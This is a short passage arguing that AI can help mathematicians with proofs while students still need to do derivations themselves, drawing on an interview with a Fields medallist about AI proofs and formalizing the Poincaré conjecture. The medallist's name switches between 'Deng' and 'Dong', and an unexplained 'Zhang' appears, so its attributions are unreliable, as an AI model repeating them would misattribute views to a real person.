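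The Fields medallist Yu Deng supports part of this reply. In *菲尔兹奖得主邓煜谈AI数学证明* (邓, 2026), he describes a cycle in which AI builds on human ideas, people learn from its proofs, and AI then learns from what they do next. He would also let AI test the steps of a person's plan and work out the technical details. But he insists that people must remain in charge and that AI companies should give proper credit for the ideas their systems use.

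This reply applies best to people who are already mathematicians, who can read an AI's proof critically because they have spent years writing their own. Dong recognizes the problem for students, and told Zhang that those who let AI do their coursework lose practice in higher-order thinking. He values mathematical training more for the habits of mind it develops, such as noticing a small difference or a gap in an argument, than for the theorems it teaches.

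People mostly develop those habits by doing derivations themselves. Dong said something similar about formalizing the Poincaré conjecture, where repeatedly going over Grigori Perelman's proof had led to a new understanding of the mathematics. The laborious work he wants to give to AI therefore helps people learn to set directions and judge results, and students will still need to do some of it even when a machine could.
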